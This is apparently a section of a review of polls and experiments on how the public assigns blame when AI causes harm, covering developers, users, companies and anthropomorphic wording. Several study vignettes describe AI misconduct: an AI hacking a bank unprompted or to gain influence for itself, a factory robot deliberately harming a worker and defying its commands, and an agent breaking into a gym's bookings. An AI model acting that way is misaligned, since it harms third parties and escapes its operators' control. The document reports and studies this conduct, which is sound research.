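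The 42% for audits is probably the most misleading number in the British poll. When the American polling firm Verasight asked about proposed AI rules, 89% agreed with requiring companies to submit their most powerful models to independent review. Britons may be somewhat less keen on audits than Americans, but that is unlikely to explain a 47-point gap. Verasight asked whether people agreed with the rule, while the British poll had them choose from a list. Someone choosing from a list may tick liability and regulation, think those are enough, and leave audits unticked without objecting to them.

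### Who should deal with the harm

A Carnegie Mellon University study, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), examines this forward-looking duty in more detail. It surveyed 960 people in the United States in August and September 2025 about generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Each participant read one of 24 short stories about an invented chatbot called Waso, many of them based on real incidents. In one, someone asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests one that contains nuts. In another, a lawyer copies Waso's output into court filings without checking it.

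The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions. Some read only how the person was using the chatbot and had to imagine what might go wrong, while others also read about the failure. Eight specialists in responsible AI had checked beforehand whether each story illustrated the intended type of failure. At the end, all participants wrote in their own words who should address the potential harms of generative AI, and the researchers sorted the answers by the parties they mentioned.

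Participants could name as many parties as they liked. Government and regulators appeared in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7%, users in 11.6% and the general public in 7.1%. Some participants (29.5%) wanted a shared effort. Many thought companies were best placed and most obliged to act because "They built it", and looked to government to make sure they acted.

Government ranked a distant third in the British poll but is level with the companies here. The difference between blame and prevention can't explain the whole gap, because the two studies also differ in country, format and type of harm. But the same pattern appeared within the British poll, where respondents rarely blamed government yet often wanted it to act. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that people answer differently when asked who is to blame and who should prevent the harm.

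Li and colleagues' participants also gave more attention to users than respondents in the chatbot survey gave to customers. One participant wrote, "It's really the user's responsibility to understand what limitations generative AI has". Li and colleagues suspect that this expects too much of users, since most get little clear information about those limitations. The stories may also have encouraged such answers, because they described output that a user could check. A cook can read through a recipe for nuts, and a lawyer can look up a citation. A user can't similarly check an AI system that enters somebody else's computer while she is asleep, so the 11.6% may not apply to such incidents.

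These percentages also don't describe Americans in general. Li and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with an advertisement that mentioned generative AI. As a result, 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of Americans in a Pew survey. Most of those users considered themselves proficient. They may trust users to look after themselves more than the wider public does. Meta, which develops AI models, paid for part of the research, though the results are not favorable to AI companies.

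Li and colleagues cite an earlier survey of US adults that had a different result. In that survey, David and colleagues found that participants generally assigned significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. Both studies found that Americans expect a lot from government, but it is less certain whether they expect more of companies or of ordinary people.

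When Fox News asked American voters who should oversee AI, 61% chose some part of government, which is consistent with the finding about government. State governments got 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. The tech industry was the most popular single answer, with 28%, but only because support for government oversight was split among three answers.

British surveys show a similar preference for outside oversight. According to NatCen, a British social research organisation, 58% of the public think an independent regulator should ensure AI is used safely. Adults under 45 leaned more towards oversight by companies, while those aged 55 and over favoured government or an independent body. In YouGov's poll, young Britons blamed the AI company about as often as older ones did, so they seem more willing to make the company they blame for harm responsible for preventing it. This may be reasonable,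 because the company knows its own systems best.

Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey of 2,000 UK adults about AI in the media, found that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but people still held media brands directly responsible for how they use it. A broadcaster that publishes a false AI-written summary is a deployer, like the airline, and the public apparently doesn't think having a regulator excuses it.

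### The answers missing from the list

YouGov's published results for the British poll include no answer for a user or for the AI itself. The lack of a user option hardly matters for the incidents in the poll, because the company's own testers gave the AI its tasks. It would matter a lot in a case that Axios reports from Australia, where a man told his AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's bookings and took someone else's place. The man didn't ask it to break in, but he did ask for a place when none was available. A respondent who blamed him would have to pick someone else from YouGov's list or say "don't know". Blaming "the company" would also be difficult, since the firm that made the model may not be the one that sold him the agent.

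The absence of the AI from the answer options matters in both cases. YouGov headed its results on remedies with a question about preventing "rogue AI outbreaks", an anthropomorphic phrase that presents the AI as the culprit, but its list of culprits included only human parties. The published answers add up to 99%, and rounding could account for the remaining percentage point, so almost nobody can have given an answer outside the list.

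Nobody knows how many respondents would have blamed the AI if they had been given that option, but it is possible to work out how much the omission could affect the other results. If seven in every hundred respondents had switched from the company to the AI, the company would have lost its majority. It would have fallen level with the engineers only if 42 in every hundred had switched. The finding that Britons blame the company far more than its staff, the government or the victim is therefore fairly safe, though the claim that most Britons blame the company is less safe.

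Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which 1,000 US adults ranked four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI. Only 12% ranked the platform that carried the content first, but another 32% ranked it second. The title is therefore not supported by the figures, since 44% placed the platform in the top two.

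None of these surveys included a direct question about blaming the AI itself. The closest was another question to the same 1,000 people, reported in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about whether an AI system that produces false and harmful political content is an "autonomous speaker" with free-speech protection, rather than a tool that humans use. Some 45% disagreed with that idea, 23% agreed and 31% did neither. The 23% is not a measure of how many Americans would blame the AI, because the statement combines the idea that the AI is a speaker in its own right with the idea that its speech should be protected. Someone who blames the AI might well disagree because she wants its output stopped, while someone with no view on whether a machine can do wrong might agree because she dislikes censorship. Scenario experiments that offer the AI as an answer are a much better guide to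 whether people would blame it.

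## Scenario experiments: how an AI's autonomy changes whom people blame

Many people blame the AI itself when researchers give them that option. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a fictional user, Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" and says nothing about breaking the law. The AI devises its own method and hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Henry 45.

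Participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and Henry's at 42. They also thought the AI had been better able than Henry to foresee the losses, and that the losses would have been less likely without the AI than without Henry.

Henry's story is a causal chain, in which one party starts things off and another carries them out. People generally see whoever comes later in a chain as the bigger cause, so the AI's high ratings might reflect that it did the hacking. Only the AI broke a rule, which might also have raised its ratings. When participants explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of the explanations referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to broken norms. People don't always know why they judge as they do, so Carro and Lagnado changed the story in four further experiments. They recruited all their participants through Prolific, in the UK and the US.

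### Who chose to rob the bank

In the second experiment, 159 people each read one of three versions of the story. In the low-agency version, Henry sets both the goal and the means when he tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank. In the medium-agency version, he sets only the goal, as before. In the high-agency version, the AI sets both. Henry only tells it about his political plans and his hope of funding a campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and decides to hack the bank.

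| AI agency | What Henry does | Cause: Henry | Cause: AI | Blame: Henry | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Medium | Tells the AI to make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| High | Talks about his plans | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The low-agency version is a case of misuse, because the AI does what a criminal asks. The medium- and high-agency versions are closer to loss of control, because the AI does something its user never requested. They match it only partly, since nobody in the story tries and fails to stop the AI. Losses in the millions would make this a "deviation" on the scale that Stix and colleagues use, whose more serious categories involve far greater damage.

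Participants shifted most of the responsibility from Henry to the AI once the AI chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no detectable difference. They blamed the high-agency AI, which sought power for itself, no more than an AI that broke the law to complete a task it had been given. If that holds more widely, people might blame an agent like the bakery's, which chose for itself how to tidy the accounts, and not just a rebellious superintelligence.

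However, the experiment changes more than the AI's autonomy. The low-agency version calls Henry "malicious" and has him order a crime, while in the other two he is more or less innocent. This is probably largely why the blame he received fell from 87 to 50. The rise in the AI's blame from 47 to 74 is better evidence for an effect of autonomy, because the AI hacks the bank in every version. The wording may also have contributed to this rise, since the medium-agency version says the AI "took the initiative", anthropomorphic language of the kind that other experiments vary on purpose.

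Henry's average blame score of 49 in the high-agency version is odd, because he only talks about politics there. Some participants may have suspected him of dropping a hint. Participants also disagreed widely. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, was 35 points, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 100. Many people must have given Henry very little blame and many others a lot.

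The low-agency version also shows why causal ratings can't be used to measure blame. Participants rated the obedient AI 62 as a cause but only 47 for blame, whereas Henry's blame rating was slightly higher than his causal rating. They evidently thought something could cause harm without being at fault, the distinction Porter and colleagues draw. In the medium- and high-agency versions, the causal and blame ratings were close, so the paper's main findings about causes mostly apply to blame too.

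### The same crime by a person

Carro and Lagnado next swapped the roles of the human and the AI, to see how people would judge a human who did what the AI had done. Each of 160 new participants read one of two stories. In one, the AI told Henry to make money by hacking the bank, and he obeyed. In the other, it told him only to make money, and the hacking was his own idea. The table compares these ratings with those from the second experiment.

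| Act | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the bank | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on orders | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Tells the other only to make money | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Hacks the bank without orders to do so | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

Participants rated the human higher in every row, for both cause and blame. The widest gap, 40 points of blame, was for hacking the bank on orders. Participants seem to have considered following orders a fairly good excuse for the AI but not for Henry.

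Carro and Lagnado attribute this to perceived autonomy. A person who receives a criminal order can refuse, so obeying it looks like a choice, whereas an obedient AI looks like someone else's tool. If they are right, people may become less willing to excuse an obedient AI as they get used to AI systems that refuse criminal requests, because an AI that could have refused looks less like a tool.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, reached a similar explanation in a different way. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a bank employee who handled loan applications with either another employee or an AI, and about something going wrong, such as discrimination against applicants. The story gave no reason to suspect either partner, and participants used sliders to rate how responsible the employee was. When the mistake was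 serious and participants were judging someone else, they gave the employee 66 points out of 100 with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. The difference was smaller, 48 against 41, in one study where participants imagined being the employee.

Participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human partner, and this helped to account statistically for the shift towards the employee, while mind perception did not. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't register their predictions in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the effect appeared in all four studies. People held an employee more responsible with an AI partner than with a human partner, but they could still hold the AI more responsible than the employee. If 50 on the slider is an even split, the participants who gave themselves 48 put slightly more responsibility on the AI.

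Nyilasy and colleagues' finding seems to clash with that of Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*. Brailsford and colleagues asked 321 people about the outcomes of decisions that a human and an AI had made together. Carro and Lagnado report that participants tended to hold the AI more responsible than the human. Both results can be true, because Brailsford and colleagues compared the human with the AI, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared AI partners with human ones.

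*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) conflicts with these findings. Its three studies, with 628 participants, described humans and machines acting independently of each other in driving, medicine and the military. Participants gave more blame to whoever had violated a norm, regardless of whether the violator was a human or a machine. This may be partly because nobody in these cases depends on anyone else's orders, so the machine doesn't look like somebody's tool. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the AI that chose to hack a bank still got 20 points less blame than Henry did for the same decision.

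The type of wrongdoing probably matters too. Hacking a bank is a deliberate crime, and intention seems to add more blame for humans than for machines. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) gave 2,647 people a story about a crash involving either a human taxi driver or a self-driving taxi. Some participants learned that the crash was intentional and others that it wasn't. Intention added about 12 points of blame for the human driver and only about 6 for the car. If this pattern holds for other kinds of harm, people would blame a human more than an AI for a deliberate crime, but the difference could easily disappear in an accident.

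Driving experiments differ on whether people blame the machine or the human more. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study of almost 5,000 people, who put more of the blame on the human when a human and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes. In a study by Stojilović and colleagues, participants at first blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver, by 64 to 60, but the gap disappeared after they read five more pieces of evidence.

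Any general claim that people blame AI more than humans, or less, is therefore likely to be wrong in some ordinary situation. The vanishing gap is perhaps the most useful of these findings, because it suggests that people rely on their expectations about machines when they know little about a case, and rely more on the facts as they learn them. Someone who has only read a headline about a real incident will mostly judge it by those expectations.

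### When the developer enters the story

In the earlier experiments, Henry and the AI were the only candidates for blame. In the fourth, Carro and Lagnado told 160 participants about the AI's developer too. In the low-agency version, where Henry orders the crime, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the medium-agency version, the developer had not tested the AI's safety adequately, and Henry asked for money and then left the AI unsupervised while he went out for groceries.

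| Version | Party | Cause | Blame | Able to foresee the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Henry orders the crime | Henry | 86 | 88 | 71 |
| Low: Henry orders the crime | AI | 54 | 49 | 53 |
| Low: Henry orders the crime | Developer | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Medium: the AI chooses the crime | Henry | 38 | 36 | 25 |
| Medium: the AI chooses the crime | AI | 73 | 68 | 61 |
| Medium: the AI chooses the crime | Developer | 82 | 82 | 62 |

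In the medium-agency version, the developer got more blame than the AI that robbed the bank. Participants also rated the developer as more of a cause, though that difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. They judged the developer about equally harshly in both versions, so they seem to have considered ignoring a test result and failing to test properly equally bad.

The shopping trip makes this version similar to the bakery case, where the bookkeeper gave a vague instruction and went to lunch. In the story, the developer even said that users were supposed to supervise the AI continuously. Elish would have reason to expect people to blame Henry, who was the nearest human and had apparently neglected a duty. Yet he got 36 points of blame, while the developer got 82. On this evidence, a company may not persuade the public by saying "the user should have been watching" when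 its own testing was poor.

Henry's ratings were also lower than when the story had no developer. In the medium-agency version, his causal rating fell from 51 to 38 and his blame from 50 to 36, even though the shopping trip now counted against him. The AI's ratings didn't change by more than chance would explain. When Henry was a criminal, adding a reckless developer didn't reduce his blame, which stayed at 87 or 88.

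Participants who read about the developer also thought it more likely that the losses would have happened without Henry. In the criminal version, the average rose from 24 to 59 out of 100. They may have reasoned that once such a system was on the market, somebody else would have set it off. But they blamed him just as much, so people apparently don't excuse a wrongdoer because someone else would have done the same thing.

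The fall in the innocent Henry's ratings may not be due to the negligent developer. Carro and Lagnado compared these participants with a separate group from the second experiment, who were nearly nine years younger on average, and the falls in cause and blame were only just statistically significant. Their fifth experiment raises a bigger doubt. It left the developer out and told 160 people that the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. This description alone lowered Henry's causal rating in the medium-agency version from 51 to 25, twice the drop that came with the negligent developer.

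No one had been added to the story, and no one had behaved any worse. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility across more components and left less for Henry. If so, some of the effect of adding a developer may also come from having a third item to rate. An experimenter could check by adding a party that plainly did nothing wrong, such as the electricity supplier, and seeing whether Henry's ratings still fell.

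Carro and Lagnado mainly tested which part of an AI people hold responsible. In the medium-agency version, participants rated the agentic tool 78 as a cause and 79 for blame, and the language model 69 and 70. In the low-agency version, the ratings of the two parts did not differ reliably. So when the AI chose the crime, participants put slightly more blame on the part that acted than on the part that planned. Participants rated pieces of software and heard nothing about who had made them, so the results don't show whether people would blame the payments company more in the bakery case, where one company supplies the model and another supplies the power to make payments.

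Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts by itself. That is true as a description of people, but it mostly doesn't address Matthias's argument that nobody would be *fairly* to blame when a machine did something its makers could not have predicted. The developer in these stories either knew of the danger or skipped tests that could have revealed it, and so can fairly be blamed.

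None of the five experiments includes the harder case of a developer that ran every reasonable test and was unlucky, although the dispute over strict liability is about exactly such developers. In the crash experiment, Stojilović and colleagues found that participants blamed a driver or car less if it had tried to prevent the crash, and the 14 versions of the story that drew the most blame all featured one that hadn't tried. This suggests that a careful developer would probably get well under 82 points, but nobody knows whether the figure would be 60 or 10.

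### Why blame can add up to more than 100

In the medium-agency version with the developer, the average blame ratings for Henry, the AI and the developer add up to 187. *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024) reports two experiments in which university students read about failures of automation and rated the responsibility of operators, developers and the AI. Those ratings also added up to more than 100%, which Schoenherr and Thomson took as a sign that the students were not being wholly rational.

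Calling the students irrational seems too harsh. Suppose two lifeguards on duty both fall asleep, and a swimmer drowns whom either could easily have saved. Each is as much to blame as if the other had not been there, because one lifeguard's falling asleep doesn't excuse the other's, so ratings of 90 and 90 are sensible. The ratings have to add up to 100 only if the question is about shares of something fixed, such as compensation for the swimmer's family. Whether the students were irrational therefore depends on which question they thought they were answering.

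Still, people don't treat each party's blame as entirely separate either. Meier and colleagues found in their third study that blame for one party reduced blame for the other, whether that party was human or machine. The innocent Henry's ratings also fell when the developer was included. Henry and the AI together received about 124 points of blame without the developer and about 105 with the developer, who received 82. Less than a quarter of the developer's blame can therefore have come from the other two, and the rest added to the total.

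Adding the developer lowered the AI's blame rating only slightly, from 74 to 68, but cut its share of all the blame from 60% to 37%. A court that divided fault in proportion to these ratings would therefore assign much less of it to the AI, even though participants blamed the AI almost as much as before. People who have to divide 100 points may not keep to those proportions, and experiments with mock jurors are a better guide to how they divide legal fault.

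In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm by self-driving cars and robot soldiers. Participants blamed people who did the driving or fighting more than people who left it to a machine. As the humans became less involved, participants shifted blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. The results held whether participants rated the degree of blame or divided a total amount of blame, so the answer format may matter less for the broad pattern.

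### Whether blaming the AI lets the company off

If people blame the machine, they may blame the company behind it less. Scholars often call this scapegoating. A company says that the algorithm made the decision, and the executives and engineers who shaped the algorithm escape attention. Killoran and Park (2026) discuss this worry in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*. They agree that an AI can't be morally responsible, but they think the public's blame is still useful because it can show investigators where something went wrong. For instance, when people complain that they couldn't change a system's decision, somebody probably designed the system to run without human oversight.

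Their leading case doesn't quite fit the worry. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that its algorithm had denied care that physicians had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions, so it gains little when the public blames the algorithm.

The crash experiment is the best evidence that people can blame a machine without excusing the firm. Once they had all the facts, participants blamed the self-driving taxi about as much as the human driver. They also gave the taxi company 68 points of blame when its car drove itself, compared with 35 when it employed a driver. The taxi company deployed the AI, as the airline did in YouGov's chatbot survey, where most people also blamed the airline's side. Even the injured driver of the other car got slightly more blame when the taxi drove itself,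 26 points compared with 21, so people seem to spread blame more widely when a machine is driving.

Blame for humans and blame for the AI can also change separately. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), considerations of fairness and harm increased participants' blame for an AI's designers and users but had little or no effect on their blame for the AI. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, with cases based on publicised AI failures, in which participants judged an AI more wrong when it had violated a moral norm but did not judge the organisation, the programmers or the users more wrong.

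*Exploring How Users Attribute Responsibilities Across Different Stakeholders in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen, Tsai and Yuan, 2024) reports a survey of 1,173 people about the videos recommended by YouTube Kids, a video service for children. Respondents held the AI more responsible than the company or the developers, for normal recommendations as well as abnormal ones. This result looks more favourable to companies, but the answers can't all have been about blame, because nobody does wrong by recommending a suitable cartoon. Many respondents may simply have meant that the AI picks the videos, which is a correct causal judgment.

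Blaming the AI doesn't generally seem to excuse a company when people know the company was careless. It might when they know nothing about the company's conduct, and the trade-off Meier and colleagues found is a reason to take that possibility seriously. The direct way to test this is to remove the AI from the list of parties people can blame and see who gets its share of the blame, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

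### Invented cases and real incidents

Henry's story opens with the words "Investigations confirmed", so participants knew what the AI had done and how the developer had tested it. In the UnitedHealth case, by contrast, the families and the insurer still dispute whether the algorithm decided anything. All of Carro and Lagnado's experiments also used the same bank robbery, and roughly 50 to 80 people read each version, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures. Participants gave their answers online by moving a slider, and they risked nothing if they got it wrong.

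In *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023) studied unprompted reactions to real incidents, using tweets from the month after well-known events. These included a fatal self-driving Uber crash and the failure of an algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades. Of the 1,342 tweets they read closely, 563 held somebody or something responsible. The algorithm received 28% of the blame, the company 13%, the government 12% and the wider system 11%. Some of the tweets were about scandals and road accidents that involved no AI, so the algorithm's share for AI incidents alone was probably higher.

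People who tweet about a scandal aren't a representative sample of the public, but they hadn't been given a scenario in which the AI "took the initiative", and they still blamed the algorithm more than any other party. They blamed the government almost as often as the company. Carro and Lagnado's participants couldn't blame the government because it wasn't among the parties they were asked to rate.

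## Experiments on humanlike AI and on warnings of catastrophe

Critics of anthropomorphic language worry that it leads people to blame the machine and excuse the company behind it. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, give an example from OpenAI, which warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". That sentence describes the program as making the mistakes and doesn't mention the company. Freire and colleagues also warn that such language can hide the human decisions behind a system.

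Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* describes how Stanford Medical Center gave priority COVID-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in 2020, while some remote workers made the list. Its leaders apologised and blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms". Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also held signs reading "We don't trust them", presumably meaning the leaders, so they apparently blamed both. Researchers can test whether this is typical by varying how humanlike an AI seems and checking whether this shifts blame away from the company.

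### An AI with a name and a hobby

In the first of Joo's three studies, 180 people read cases based on real incidents, including the vaccine list and a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 points of responsibility for each case, on average giving the programmer 40, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8. They also rated how much of a mind they thought the AI had, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with about four more points of responsibility for the AI and about three fewer for the company.

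That is what the critics would predict, but it doesn't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused the shift. To test this, Joo ran two further studies that gave some participants a humanlike AI and others a plain one. In the second study, the humanlike version of the vaccine program was a tall 30-year-old called Tay, who liked hiking and had a dog. The 163 participants rated each party's fault separately. In the third study, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The humanlike version was a guitar player called Tony who could "make intentional decisions", and the 101 participants divided 100 points among the parties.

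| Party | Rating out of 7, plain AI | Rating out of 7, humanlike AI | Share of 100, plain AI | Share of 100, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6 | 10 |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29 | 23 |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 23 | 25 |
| Company's AI management team | – | – | 31 | 30 |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11 | 11 |

Participants blamed the humanlike AI more in both studies. The company lost six points when participants had to divide 100 points of blame, but with a fixed total, giving more to the AI always leaves less for others. Separate ratings are therefore a better test of whether people excuse the company. In those ratings, participants did not excuse it, and its blame rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance.

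Even the evidence for the company's six-point loss is weak. Joo tested only for a fall, and the result would not have been significant in a standard two-sided test. Joo also hadn't predicted which party would benefit from a humanlike AI, although the first study had already suggested it would be the company. Some of the company's points went to its programmer, and the combined share of the company, the programmer and the management team fell only from 83 to 79. Joo urges caution too, because the result depends on how one measures blame, and notes that the company got more blame than the AI throughout.

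Tony's description made the AI sound friendly, but it also gave participants a reason to hold him responsible. It mentioned "situational awareness" and intentional decisions, which are close to the Path Model's conditions for deserving blame. Someone who believed the description and blamed Tony was arguably reasoning well from a strange premise. Real companies rarely describe their software as having a dog, but they do describe it as making decisions.

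### A robot that means to do harm

Whether an AI intends harm matters more than whether it has hobbies. In *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) ran three experiments in which they told a total of 613 Americans about a factory robot called George and a worker called Lucy. In one version, George malfunctions and harms Lucy by accident. In the other, he has learned that he can work faster without her interference, and harms her on purpose. Lucy dies in the first experiment and cuts her finger in the second. In the third, nobody gets hurt, but George stops taking Lucy's commands and changes the work protocols, which costs the company about a fifth of its profit for the quarter.

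| Harm | George's action | Blame: AI | Blame: company | Blame: developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy dies | Accidental | 2.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Lucy dies | Intentional | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Lucy cuts her finger | Accidental | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Lucy cuts her finger | Intentional | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| The company loses profit | Accidental | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| The company loses profit | Intentional | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

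The ratings run from 1 to 7. In all three experiments, participants blamed George more when he acted on purpose. Blame for the company and the developers stayed about the same after the death and rose in the two milder cases. Participants may have reasoned that a robot that decides to hurt or ignore people is worse engineered than one that breaks down. They blamed the developers most in every version.

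The punishments were the only sign that participants might excuse the company when George killed Lucy on purpose. They would have punished it with a severity of 68 out of 100, compared with 73 when the killing was an accident, but that difference could be due to chance.

The lost-profit story is the closest to a loss of control, because the robot stops obeying the person meant to command it. Participants blamed the intentional robot more than the faulty one in this story, even though they saw no more of a mind in it, which complicates the idea that people must see more of a mind in an AI before they blame it more. In the stories where Lucy got hurt, participants did attribute more agency and more capacity for experience to the intentional robot, and the perceived capacity for experience helped account statistically for the extra blame.

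In every version of Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's experiments, the robot was named George and called "he", so the experiments compare one humanlike robot with another. They can't show what the results would have been if the robot had had an impersonal label instead.

### Changing only the words

An early experiment tested whether the way an AI is described changes whom people hold responsible for art made with it. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 as the work of an algorithm, and the Parisian collective that had selected and printed it kept the money. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, invented a similar story and described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an artist in its own right. When the AI was described as an artist, participants held it and the technologist who had built it more responsible,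 and the human artist who used it less responsible.

Humanlike language moved responsibility away from the user, here the human artist, and towards the developer, here the technologist, which the critics would not expect. The pattern was much the same whether the picture sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law. Responsibility for a picture may work differently from responsibility for an injury, since many people want to be responsible for a picture.

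Petersen and Almor told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which several people go to hospital and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. tries to give good advice and makes an error. The other version describes it as an instrument created by a company and puts the fatal recommendation in the passive voice.

Petersen and Almor conclude that presenting the AI as an agent reduced the company's responsibility, which would directly support the worry, but the reduction appears only in a statistical model that adjusts for each student's experience with AI. The unadjusted averages were nearly identical and leaned slightly the other way. Students assigned the company 72 out of 100 for responsibility when the AI was presented as an agent and 69 when it was presented as an instrument, and they assigned the AI 50 and 49.

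Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, 815 people in the United States, none with a background in computer science, read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Of them, 97 read warnings of catastrophe. The other 718 read neutral articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products.

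The neutral articles came in two versions with the same content. In the humanlike version, the researchers made the AI the one acting and used verbs associated with humans, as in "AI is crafting content". In the plain version, they described the AI as something people use, or chose a more mechanical verb. For example, some people read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

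Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI by how responsible each was in six short cases. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, safety testing, jobs and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues then compared how much the answers had changed among readers of the two versions.

They reported the results as Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the results than another does. A factor of 7 in favour of "no effect" means the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made a difference of a plausible size.

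Hou and colleagues treat factors above 3 as moderate evidence, factors above 10 as strong, and factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. The table gives the factors in favour of no effect.

| Question | All neutral articles | Language models only | Recommendation systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
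| Responsibility of the AI | 7.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Loss of control | 7.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Together, the articles give moderate evidence that humanlike wording changed neither whom people held responsible nor how much they feared losing control. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the study's 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI will match human teachers.

For language models alone, though, three of the four factors in the table are inconclusive. This matters because people who worry about losing control of AI tend to have language models in mind, not film recommenders. The fourth factor gives moderate evidence that humanlike wording didn't reduce the developer's responsibility. The critics' main concern was that it would.

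Hou and colleagues designed their test to detect shifts of about an eighth of each scale, or a quarter of a place in the ranking, so their finding of "no effect" doesn't rule out smaller shifts. They point out that even small shifts could matter across a very large audience.

Another problem was that the questionnaire itself used some humanlike language for everyone. After reading, all participants ranked a case in which a restaurant's chatbot "gives incorrect information" about opening hours, and responded to a statement that AI systems may increasingly "act in ways" nobody fully understands. Participants who had just read carefully plain prose also saw this wording, which may have slightly narrowed the difference between the two groups.

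### Why users came first

Before they read anything, Hou and colleagues' participants ranked users as the most responsible on average, at about 1.8 (where 1 is the most responsible), followed by developers or deployers at about 2.0 and the AI at about 2.2. The order was the same in all five groups of readers. However, the averages were all close to 2.0, which is what each party would have averaged if everyone had ranked them at random.

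This looks like a contradiction of the robbery experiment by Carro and Lagnado, whose participants blamed the AI much more than the user. The difference is probably in the cases. These are the six that Hou and colleagues used for the first ranking:

- Someone gets inaccurate news from an AI system and posts about it.
- A student copies a wrong answer into a maths assignment.
- A business sends a customer a report without noticing the AI's small mistakes.
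- Someone deliberately uses AI to run a misinformation campaign.
- A restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction.
- A city employee puts an inaccurate AI summary into a briefing, and the city spends its money on the wrong repairs.

In five of the six cases, a person either misuses the AI or passes on its output without checking it. It is natural to blame the user, as it would be to blame the student for copying from an unreliable classmate. The AI in the robbery experiment chose a crime that nobody had requested, and nothing like that happens in the six cases or in the six that participants ranked after reading.

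The restaurant case is also ambiguous about who the user is. It could be the customer, who typed the question, or the restaurant, which uses the chatbot to serve its customers and is certainly the deployer. Two people who both blamed the restaurant could therefore have ranked different options first. And because "developer or deployer" was a single option, nobody could separate the restaurant from the company that made its chatbot, a distinction that mattered a great deal in YouGov's chatbot survey.

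The choice of cases also affects the result on wording. When a student has plainly failed to check an answer, a humanlike verb is unlikely to change anyone's mind. People could disagree more about a case like the bakery's, where the agent moved money without being told to, so it would have been a harder test.

### What the warnings changed

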